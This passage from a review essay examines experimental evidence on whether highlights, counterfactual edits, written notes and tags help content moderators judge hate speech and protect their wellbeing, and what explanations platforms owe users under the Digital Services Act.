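But a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning. Park and colleagues used a language model to discard any version whose meaning was too far from the original, then picked the best of the rest by hand. A counterfactual only has to change the classifier's label, and changing the meaning is often the easiest way to do that. A moderator can judge the original post from a good paraphrase. If she saw only the counterfactual about tourists, she would probably keep the post, which would be right for the sentence she read but may not be right for the original.

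A paraphrase also replaces the insult, whereas a counterfactual normally appears next to it. If milder wording barely improves readers' mood when it replaces the insult, it is unlikely to help much when the insult is still visible. The drawback of having to guess the original wording shouldn't apply to counterfactuals, though, because the reader can see both versions.

A platform could combine the two by showing the counterfactual first and the original only on request. This would give the moderator time to prepare, but she would need to open the original almost every time to decide. One HateBuffer participant also found that revealing a hidden target made it more dramatic.

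### Blurred and grey images

Park and colleagues based HateBuffer partly on image research that is less encouraging than it first appears. In that research, blurring images and removing their colour seemed to help moderators without harming their decisions.

In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020), crowdworkers each sorted nine images into categories such as sexual, graphic and safe. Some saw the images unblurred, and others saw them with a fixed medium or strong blur. The rest started with a strong blur and, depending on their group, could reduce it with a slider, clear small areas by clicking, or clear them temporarily by moving the pointer over them. The fixed blurs lowered accuracy by 12 and 27 percentage points. The adjustable blurs didn't significantly affect accuracy.

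People with the slider reported significantly more positive feelings than people who saw unblurred images. Those who used the pointer reported significantly less emotional exhaustion, and 18 per cent of them said they would feel emotionally drained by the work, compared with 40 per cent of those with unblurred images. But negative feelings hardly differed between the groups, and Das and colleagues found no significant differences on the Scale of Positive and Negative Experience. Park and colleagues got the same result with text on that scale, which is the only measure of feeling the two experiments share.

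The exhaustion result also depends partly on people's predictions. After judging only nine images, they had to say whether they would feel used up at the end of a working day or dread getting up for the job, and they may not predict that well.

Of the people who used the clicking design, 51 per cent expected to feel drained, more than with no blur. HateBuffer's reveal buttons also required clicking. A version that shows the original word while the pointer rests on it would be easy to build and might be less tiring.

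In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tested simpler versions, greyscale and blurring, with professional reviewers doing live review work at Google. Greyscale increased the reviewers' positive feelings, while blurring irritated them. Neither changed their negative feelings. The reviewers had worked with unaltered images first, so they knew what had changed and may have expected it to help.

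Larger simulations have since found that fixed blurring and greyscale do not reduce negative feelings, anxiety or unwanted memories of the images, even for people who chose the altered images. Most of those who chose greyscale still said it had made the images less upsetting. The same gap between opinions and scores appeared with HateBuffer. Imagining bulletproof glass in front of the screen, another distancing technique, also failed to protect the 202 participants in *No evidence of protection* (2026).

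Text may still be harder to soften than images. A moderator can often recognise gore from its outline without seeing every wound, but the meaning of a text is both what upsets her and what she has to judge. However, *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) notes that blurring can also obscure what a moderator needs to see in an image, and that earlier tests of blurring and greyscale raised concerns about eye strain.

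Softening harmful posts may suit ordinary users better than moderators. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) proposes that AI alter such posts to suit each reader instead of removing them or showing them to fewer people. Someone scrolling through a feed doesn't have to decide whether a post breaks a rule, so she has less reason to work out what the original insult was.

### What one questionnaire can pick up

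All these experiments measured feelings during or soon after a task, but moderators do this work for months or years. A display with no measurable effect after 20 minutes might still matter after a year if it prevents a little distress each day. A display that helps at first could also stop helping once its novelty wears off.

Lower discomfort isn't always a good sign over such periods. Park and colleagues point out that repeated exposure can numb people's emotional reactions and reduce their empathy, or make them more sensitive. A numbed moderator would report little distress after a bad shift, so her questionnaire answers would look like those of someone whose tools were working.

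The interviews cover some things that the scales leave out, such as a moderator's fear of absorbing hateful opinions, which none of the feelings on the emotion scale would capture. Researchers could test whether moderators do absorb these opinions by asking about their attitudes before and after the task, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their stereotype questions, but the questions would need to be better.

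But we can't conclude from the interviews that HateBuffer protected anyone. Each participant did the main task with only one version of the comments, so those who praised the softer wording had to imagine how they would have felt without it. They also knew what the feature was for and were speaking to the team that designed it. The scales are better evidence of immediate mood because participants answered them without having to compare the two versions.

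People may also play down their distress or avoid criticising a tool. Das and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers seemed to hold back negative comments about the interfaces, perhaps because the people paying them had also built the interfaces.

Employees have more to lose by admitting discomfort. According to BusinessWorld, non-disclosure agreements prevent moderators from discussing the exact details of their work. One Filipino moderator, who wanted to remain anonymous to avoid problems with an employer, reported sleeping about four hours a night instead of seven. If a platform asks its moderators how they feel, some will probably say they are fine even when they are not. If every group holds back equally, a comparison between displays can still be fair, but the differences will look smaller than they are.

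Researchers also lack questionnaires designed for content reviewers. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) had to draw on 143 validation studies from neighbouring fields. It calls for measures that are reliable in the cultures and settings where reviewers work, and warns that those under the greatest strain probably have the least access to care.

### Moderators at work

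Nguyen and colleagues' experiment seems to be the only one that has measured feelings under both saliency maps and counterfactuals, and its participants were crowdworkers. Recent surveys of working moderators describe their health and conditions but don't compare ways of displaying a post. In *The People Behind the Screens*, a survey of 206 moderators by the international trade union federation UNI Global Union, 81 per cent said their employer needed to do more for their mental health. A union survey may attract people with grievances, and this one doesn't show whether a different display would help.

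Working conditions could also change the effect of a display. At the speeds in the HateBuffer experiment, a moderator would get through about 330 comments an hour if they were shown as written, or 230 if the insults were softened. With softening, she would read fewer hateful comments if her hours were fixed, but would spend longer on the same number if she had a quota. The same applies to any explanation that takes time to read.

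Park and colleagues cite research in which commercial moderators often preferred a few severe cases to many mildly offensive ones, because the mild ones took more thought and time. For these moderators, a quick highlight on an ugly post may be less uncomfortable than a gentler version they have to puzzle over.

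## Whether explanations improve moderation decisions

An explanation that doesn't improve a moderator's mood could still be worth showing if it helped her make fewer mistakes. To pass the test that Carton and colleagues propose, it would have to lead her to overturn the classifier's wrong decisions more often than its correct ones.

"More often" has to mean in more cases, not just at a higher rate. Let a be the share of posts that the classifier labels correctly, e the share of its errors that the moderator overturns, and s the share of its correct verdicts that she overturns. With two labels, her accuracy is

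a(1 − s) + (1 − a)e

Suppose a classifier is right on 90 posts in 100, and a moderator overturns half of its errors and a tenth of its correct verdicts. She fixes 5 posts and spoils 9, which leaves 86 right, four fewer than the classifier gets alone. To improve on this classifier, she has to overturn its errors at more than nine times the rate at which she overturns its correct verdicts. A good explanation would help her overturn more errors without overturning many more correct verdicts.

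Complementary performance, in which a person and a classifier together do better than either would alone, is rare. *COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which teams of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. One obstacle is over-reliance, or following the system when it is wrong.

### Highlights on toxic comments

Carton and colleagues first asked 108 people whether they found comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages toxic, with about 54 people rating each of the 96 comments. Another 480 people then predicted what share of a comment's raters had found it toxic: less than a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. Each prediction therefore had a correct answer that didn't depend on the researchers' own views. The second group judged 48 comments each and earned five cents for every correct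 prediction.

The researchers deliberately chose many comments that the classifier got wrong, so it put only 37.5 per cent of the comments in the study in the correct band, compared with 86 per cent normally. Participants could not do well just by trusting it, and the instructions warned them that it was not entirely reliable. Each of the six displays had 80 participants.

| Display | Correct | Rated too low | Rated too high | Seconds per comment |
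|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |
| Prediction and one highlighted passage | 52.6% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.65 |
| Prediction and highlighted keywords | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.88 |

Adding highlights to the prediction made no difference to accuracy. The experiment was large enough to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5 points, which implies a margin of error of about 3.5 points. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, at least for this kind of highlighting, which marked words as toxic or not without showing how toxic they were.

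People and the classifier did not complement each other either. People who saw the prediction were slightly less accurate than people who saw only the comment, although the difference could be chance. Those who saw the prediction chose the classifier's answer 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 43.2 per cent for those who didn't. Their accuracy rose on comments where the classifier was right and fell where it was wrong. Carton and colleagues conclude that participants were as likely to reject correct predictions as incorrect ones. Highlights did not change how often people agreed with the classifier overall.

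Adding highlights to the prediction did save 1.92 seconds per comment, which would add up to 32 minutes over 1,000 comments. But the prediction alone had slowed people down, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion. Compared with showing only the comment, showing the prediction and highlights together would save about three and a half minutes per 1,000 comments, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

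When people saw highlights without the prediction, they underrated toxicity more often and overrated it less often. In 1,000 comments, they would rate 353 as less toxic than the first group had, up from 276, and 133 as more toxic, down from 179. Both changes were statistically significant, but the net increase of 31 errors was not.

The 32 minutes and the 77 extra under-ratings come from different comparisons, so it would be wrong to weigh one against the other. When the prediction was already shown, adding highlights raised under-ratings only from 315 to 337 and lowered over-ratings from 160 to 139, and neither change was significant. Under-rating a comment also does not necessarily mean failing to remove it, because someone who guesses that 60 per cent of people found it toxic, when 80 per cent did, may still want it taken down.

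With highlights, participants became more willing to dispute a prediction that a comment was toxic, but less willing to dispute a prediction that it was harmless. The direction of this change is still a concern for a platform that wants to catch subtle abuse, and it fits Carton and colleagues' suspicion that people miss what isn't highlighted. A moderator who reviews only flagged posts would mostly see predictions of toxicity, where the effect is more favourable.

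The keyword version marked words from a fixed list and ignored context, but it worked about as well as the neural network's highlights. If saving time is the only aim, a platform may not need a sophisticated saliency method.

### Notes about what a post implies

An explanation can give a moderator new information or present what she already has more conveniently. Highlights mostly do the second, since she can already read the post, though they also show her which words influenced the classifier. A written reason adds someone's interpretation of the post. If it improves her decisions, the improvement may come from that interpretation rather than from the written format.

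The BiasX experiment by Zhang and colleagues helps separate the two to some extent. They randomly assigned 454 crowdworkers to four displays and asked them to judge 30 posts each. For each post, participants chose one of four actions, ranging from allowing it to blocking it for everyone. Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten looked toxic but were harmless. To find the 20 difficult posts, the researchers started with posts that a classifier had mislabelled. Some participants saw only the name of the targeted group, while others saw a full note written either by the language model GPT-3.5 or by two of the researchers.

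| Display | All posts | Subtly toxic | Harmless but toxic-looking | Easy | Median seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.8% | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% | 10.6 |
| Targeted group only | 61.7% | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% | 14.6 |
| Machine-written note | 61.8% | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 15.0 |
| Expert-written note | 66.5% | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% | 14.9 |

Expert-written notes raised accuracy by 4.7 points overall, and by more than 7 points on both kinds of difficult post. Machine-written notes had no overall effect. They raised accuracy by 2.4 points on subtly toxic posts, a result Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract, but lowered it by 2.1 points on the harmless ones, cancelling most of the gain.

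Both kinds of note had the same format, so the gap between them comes from their content. GPT-3.5's notes were correct for 60 per cent of the subtly toxic posts. One post was a joke implying that people in Alabama marry their relatives, but GPT-3.5's note described it as a joke about two unrelated websites. Of the people who read that note, 40 per cent judged the post correctly, compared with 55 per cent of those who had no note.

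The expert notes, on the other hand, nearly gave away the answer. The experts who wrote them had helped choose the difficult posts and knew how they should be labelled. A note that a post "uses profanity without prejudice or hate" leaves little for the reader to decide. Given how much the notes revealed, the gain is surprisingly small. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the four actions to a choice between toxic and not toxic, people with correct notes were right about the subtly toxic posts only 64 per cent of the time. Participants evidently didn't just copy the notes, which is reassuring where notes may be wrong but limits how much correct ones can help.

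Participants shown only the name of the targeted group took as long as those shown a full note, and their overall accuracy didn't improve. Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra four seconds to thinking, since a group's name takes only a moment to read. Of these participants, 56 per cent found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41 per cent with either kind of note. Saliency maps that mainly darken the name of a nationality may have the same problem, because the moderator still has to work out what the post says about that nationality.

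Language models have improved much since GPT-3.5. Zhang and colleagues report in a footnote that GPT-4 already explained 80 per cent of the subtly toxic posts correctly. A current model would probably come closer to the expert notes, but moderators would also have more reason to trust it even when it was wrong.

### Tags and professional moderators

In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) timed 25 Snapchat moderators because professional moderators know their policy by heart, whereas crowdworkers have to learn one at the start of an experiment. Each moderator judged 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with a general description of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with coloured tags on the relevant words. In the invented post about parks, the tags might mark "Marovians" as the target and "ruin every park" as the derogatory claim. The order of the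 displays varied, and no moderator saw the same post twice.

The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4 per cent of the average of 18.14 seconds. That is about 22 minutes per 1,000 posts. The description of the rule made no difference to speed (0.02 seconds, p = 0.94). In a survey afterwards, 80 per cent of the moderators said they read these descriptions only when in doubt, and 12 per cent ignored them. 60 per cent said they used the tags consistently, and 84 per cent preferred them.

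With tags, 36 per cent of the moderators became significantly faster, 52 per cent did not change significantly and 12 per cent became slower. All those who slowed down had started with the tags, so they may still have been getting used to the posts.

The tags probably helped through their format, by saving an experienced moderator some of the search, since she could find the same words and classify the abuse without them. However, Calabrese and colleagues did not test plain highlights. Coloured words alone might have saved as much time as labelled ones, especially as Carton and colleagues found that plain highlights sped people up once a prediction was on the screen.

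Neither kind of explanation changed the moderators' accuracy, even on posts where the explanation was deliberately wrong. This suggests that experienced moderators are hard to mislead, but the study is a weak test of whether tags help. Nine posts in ten broke the rules, so someone who removed everything would have been right 90 per cent of the time. Without explanations, the moderators scored between 73 and 92 per cent. Their decisions were also scored against crowdworkers' labels, and Calabrese and colleagues point out that platforms normally treat professional moderators' decisions as correct.

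The tags were also better than any program could produce at the time. People had created them, and the researchers corrected the wrong ones by hand so that obvious mistakes wouldn't put the moderators off. The best automatic method scored only 53 per cent on F1, which combines the share of a system's tags that are right with the share of the right tags it finds. The 7.4 per cent saving is therefore an estimate of what moderators could save with better tools than existed then.

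Saving a little time on each post could matter at a platform's scale. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates, from a simulation, that about 1,000 moderators could prevent most users' engagement with hateful tweets in German, but that Arabic would need at least ten times as many. The numbers of moderators that platforms report are too small for high rates of moderation. At the speeds that Calabrese and colleagues measured, tags could let the same staff review about 8 per cent more posts. Moderators could also reach more of the hate by reviewing the highest-scored posts first, because about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2 per cent of tweets that the classifier scored highest.

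### Correct tags and random tags

*Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) most clearly separates the effect of an explanation's information from the effect of its format. In the experiment, 100 crowdworkers judged about 63 posts each. Some displays tagged words that expressed hostile intent, such as a threat or a derogatory comparison. Others tagged mentions of social groups or showed the classifier's confidence. Each type of display had a random counterpart that looked the same but carried no useful information.

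| Display | Accuracy | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 67% | 27.0 |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33.3 |
| Random intent tags | 66% | 38.3 |
| Group tags | 68% | 34.1 |
| Random group tags | 64% | 39.5 |
| Classifier's confidence | 71% | 31.8 |
| Random confidence | 67% | 33.7 |

Correct intent tags raised accuracy by 12 points, while random tags did not improve it, so the gain must come from the content of the tags. Marking the group, which is roughly what a saliency map does when it darkens "Marovians", added only one point.

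With intent tags, participants also beat the classifier, by 79 per cent to 70 per cent. Carvallo and colleagues report this 9-point gap as 12.9 per cent, which is a relative figure. Participants with tags also scored higher than people without highlights, so the result appears to be complementary performance, but much of the advantage over the classifier may have come from the separate program that produced the tags. That program was trained on annotations by GPT-4o, and its tags improved a classifier too. On the full dataset, the F1 score of the classifier HateBERT was 72.9 per cent without tags and 79.1 per cent with intent tags.

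The size of the gain is uncertain. If each participant used only one display, there were about 14 people per display, so a few unusually careful readers could have changed the result. The study also used only posts on which at least four of five senior moderators agreed, which excluded the most disputed ones.

With intent tags, crowdworkers took about six seconds longer per decision but judged better, whereas tags made Snapchat's professional moderators faster. The crowdworkers may have used the tags to learn what to look for, which the professionals already knew.

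### Short reasons and bare verdicts

Guo and colleagues compared a short reason with a verdict with no reason. They preregistered the analysis, committing to it publicly in advance. Their 232 participants each read 28 conversations between a person and a chatbot and decided whether the chatbot's last reply was toxic. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority opinion of a large set of annotators. Participants always saw the judgement of one group of those annotators, Asian millennial women with a college education. Depending on the round, they also saw one of three kinds of AI assistance, or none.

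The most successful kind of assistance named a pattern, such as promoting violence or offering a safe alternative, and added a short excerpt and a one-sentence explanation. Guo and colleagues trained a language model to pick patterns that would correct or add to the annotators' judgement. Participants were right 60.9 per cent of the time with this assistance and 49.8 per cent with none. They were right 48.2 per cent of the time when another model gave only a verdict of "toxic" or "not toxic", and 48.0 per cent when the patterns were chosen without regard to the annotators' judgement.

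The researchers calculated that the bare verdict carried at least as much useful information as the signals. The gap of nearly 13 points between them therefore seems to come mainly from format, because people could check a quoted passage against a stated reason but had no way to check a verdict. The gap between the two sets of patterns has more to do with information, though the successful signals also came with fuller explanations.

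People differed widely in how much the signals helped them. The published spread implies that about one in six gained nothing from them or did worse with them.

In the dataset as a whole, the group of women agreed with the majority 84.7 per cent of the time. If the conversations in the experiment were typical, participants could have scored about 85 per cent by copying the group's judgement from their screens, yet even with the best assistance they scored far lower. If the conversations were unusually hard, the signals may have produced complementary performance, but confirming this would require knowing how often the group was right on those conversations. The gain of 11 points over no assistance holds either way, but it was measured on chatbot replies, and moderators of social media posts might not benefit as much.

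### When the explanation argues for the wrong answer

A persuasive explanation can mislead people when the advice it supports is wrong. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied this risk in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* with 450 people in Germany who reported illegal posts, a task close to moderation. Participants had to find the illegal posts in a feed and choose the provision of German criminal law that each one broke. One group had no AI assistance, another saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. Everyone with assistance received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another.

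| AI advice | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against several options |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 86.7% chose the right provision | 82.0% chose the right provision |
| Wrong | 46.0% chose the right provision | 74.0% chose the right provision |

The difference was large and highly significant when the advice was wrong, but could be due to chance when it was correct. The wrong advice favoured the same provision in both displays. The display with several options gave stronger arguments for that provision than for the others, but participants could still see the alternatives, and most chose the right one.

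Taking both differences at face value, the arguments lose 4.7 points when the AI is right and gain 28 when it is wrong. The two displays break even when

4.7p = 28(1 − p), or p ≈ 0.86

where p is the share of cases in which the AI is right. With a more reliable AI, the single suggestion would produce slightly more correct answers overall. It was also faster, with a median of 204 seconds per report against 236 when the advice was correct. A platform could use single suggestions for routine posts and show arguments on both sides when the classifier is unsure. This would work poorly for mistakes that the classifier makes with confidence.

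People were more likely to accept a wrong provision if it was closely related to the right one than if it was irrelevant. Similarly, when a post breaks the rule against hate speech, a moderator might be more likely to accept a note that cites the rule against harassment than one that cites the rule against spam.

When a study measures only how often people agree with a classifier, over-reliance can look like success. In *Exploring Intensities of Hate Speech on Social Media*, Geleta, Eckelt and colleagues recruited 40 volunteers to test a dashboard that showed SHAP highlights, a confidence gauge and similar posts. On German posts, people with the dashboard agreed with the suggested label 76 per cent of the time, more than any other group, and the researchers conclude that the dashboard improved decisions. But their German classifier was only 68 per cent accurate at telling hate from non-hate,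 so more agreement could easily have meant more mistakes. On English posts, the dashboard group did not have the highest agreement.

### Counterfactuals in front of people who decide

Nguyen and colleagues' experiment appears to be the only test of counterfactuals in moderation, and its published accuracy figures are inconsistent. Yacoby and colleagues' interviews with eight judges provide the best evidence about how experienced decision-makers use counterfactuals. The judges first mistook the hypothetical changes for facts and then ignored them.

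The interviews directly tested whether explanations lead people to revise a decision. The judges had between 3 and 26.5 years of experience and worked through an average of 4.4 invented cases each. They saw the risk tool's recommendation, decided on the conditions of release, and only then saw the counterfactuals and could change their decisions. After the first four judges misread the display, the researchers gave the other four a live presentation with examples of how to use it. Nearly all of the second group could then explain what a counterfactual was, but this made no difference to their decisions.

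Some of the confusion came from showing both edits that would have made the recommendation stricter and edits that would have made it more lenient. Several judges asked which set applied to the defendant. Judges also asked for details about the hypothetical facts, such as what a pending charge was for, although the tool treats all pending charges alike.

A moderator could react in the same way. Nobody posted the sentence about tourists, so she may see no reason to consider it. The edit is useful only if she treats it as evidence about how far to trust the classifier's flag. One judge reasoned this way, saying that a large jump in the recommendation after one small change "would give me some pause about the underlying math". This suggests showing moderators counterfactuals in which the edit should make no difference to the decision. If replacing "park" with "garden" cleared the post about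 Marovians, a moderator would have good reason to doubt the flag. The swap from "Marovians" to "Tourists" is harder to interpret, because it might change a sound classifier's output too.

Yacoby and colleagues did not measure whether the tool's recommendations were right, so their interviews can't show whether the judges were wise to ignore the counterfactuals. Cau and Spano's loan experiment had results more favourable to counterfactuals, but its comparison with unassisted people doesn't separate the effect of the counterfactuals from the effect of having an AI's advice.

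### What a platform owes the person who posted

Someone whose post is removed needs different things from an explanation. In the European Union, the statement of reasons required by Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) is supposed to supply most of them. Platforms must also provide this statement when they demote a post or make it less visible, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

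| What the platform must state | What a highlight or an edit could add |
|---|---|
| What it has done to the post, where and for how long | Nothing |
| The facts it relied on | A highlight can point to the words |
| Whether it used automated means | Nothing |
| The law or the term of service at issue | Nothing |
| Why the post breaks it | An edit can show which part made the difference to the classifier |
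| How to seek redress | Nothing |

The statement must also be specific enough for the user to use those routes of redress effectively. A standard paragraph about hate speech may identify the right rule but not the part of his post that broke it. Snapchat's moderators mostly ignored such paragraphs because they already knew the rules. A user may not, so the paragraph is more useful to him, but he would still benefit from tags that connect the rule to his own words.

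Many users do contest decisions. Platforms reversed almost 50 million in the first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) puts this at about 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users challenged through the platforms' own systems. Appeals therefore often succeed, but their success rate is a poor guide to the error rate for all removals, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case.

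A good explanation is of limited use if the appeal form doesn't let users argue their case. In October 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain why they were appealing or provide evidence. It has since made commitments by Meta legally binding. Meta has four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

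Users can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the platform. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, has had to decide many cases in the user's favour by default because the platform did not send the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report May 2026* (2026) describes users who are frustrated with this process. No one judges the post in these cases, so the users don't learn whether it broke a rule.

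### Using an edit to appeal or rewrite

An edit can support an appeal when it shows that the classifier failed to account for context. Suppose a user writes, "They called us idiots and told us to go home." If the extra words have no weight, the toy classifier gives this post the same 0.85 probability of being hateful as "Idiots go home". Replacing "idiots" with "people" clears the post. The user could point out that his account of the abuse would be allowed only if he left out the insult. A saliency map with "idiots" in the darkest colour would support a similar argument, but he would have to infer that the word made the difference.

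For the post about Marovians, the edit is much weaker evidence, because a rule against hate speech is supposed to treat nationalities differently from tourists. To win, the user would have to argue about what the rule covers or what his post meant, and the edit doesn't help with either.

If a classifier flagged a post and a moderator then removed it, a counterfactual shows only what edit would have prevented the flag. The moderator may have had another reason for removing the post and might have removed the edited version too, in which case the user needs the moderator's reason. The counterfactual is most relevant when the platform removed the post automatically. The Digital Services Act does not allow platforms to decide complaints by automated means alone, so an appeal against such a removal should reach a person who can consider the context.

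Giving users a reason also doesn't guarantee that they will argue well. Sekwenz and colleagues had independent raters score participants' written explanations of why a post was illegal. Neither form of AI assistance made these explanations more complete or better reasoned than those written without it, even though the arguments on both sides had helped people choose the right provision. Writing an appeal is a different task, but users may have the same difficulty turning a platform's note into an argument. Asking them which rule they think was misapplied and what the moderator missed might help them more.

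An edit is more obviously useful to someone who wants to rewrite a post. Bhan and colleagues use counterfactual generation for the related purpose of making toxic text milder. But the smallest edit that gets a post past the classifier may leave it in breach of the rule, and the classifier may also flag a rewording that follows the rule. If the user saw some Marovian visitors leave litter in a park, he could say exactly that without demeaning anyone, but a classifier that reacts to the word "Marovian" would still flag the post. Before suggesting a rewording, the platform would therefore have to check it against both the classifier and the rule, and make sure it still said what the user wanted to say.
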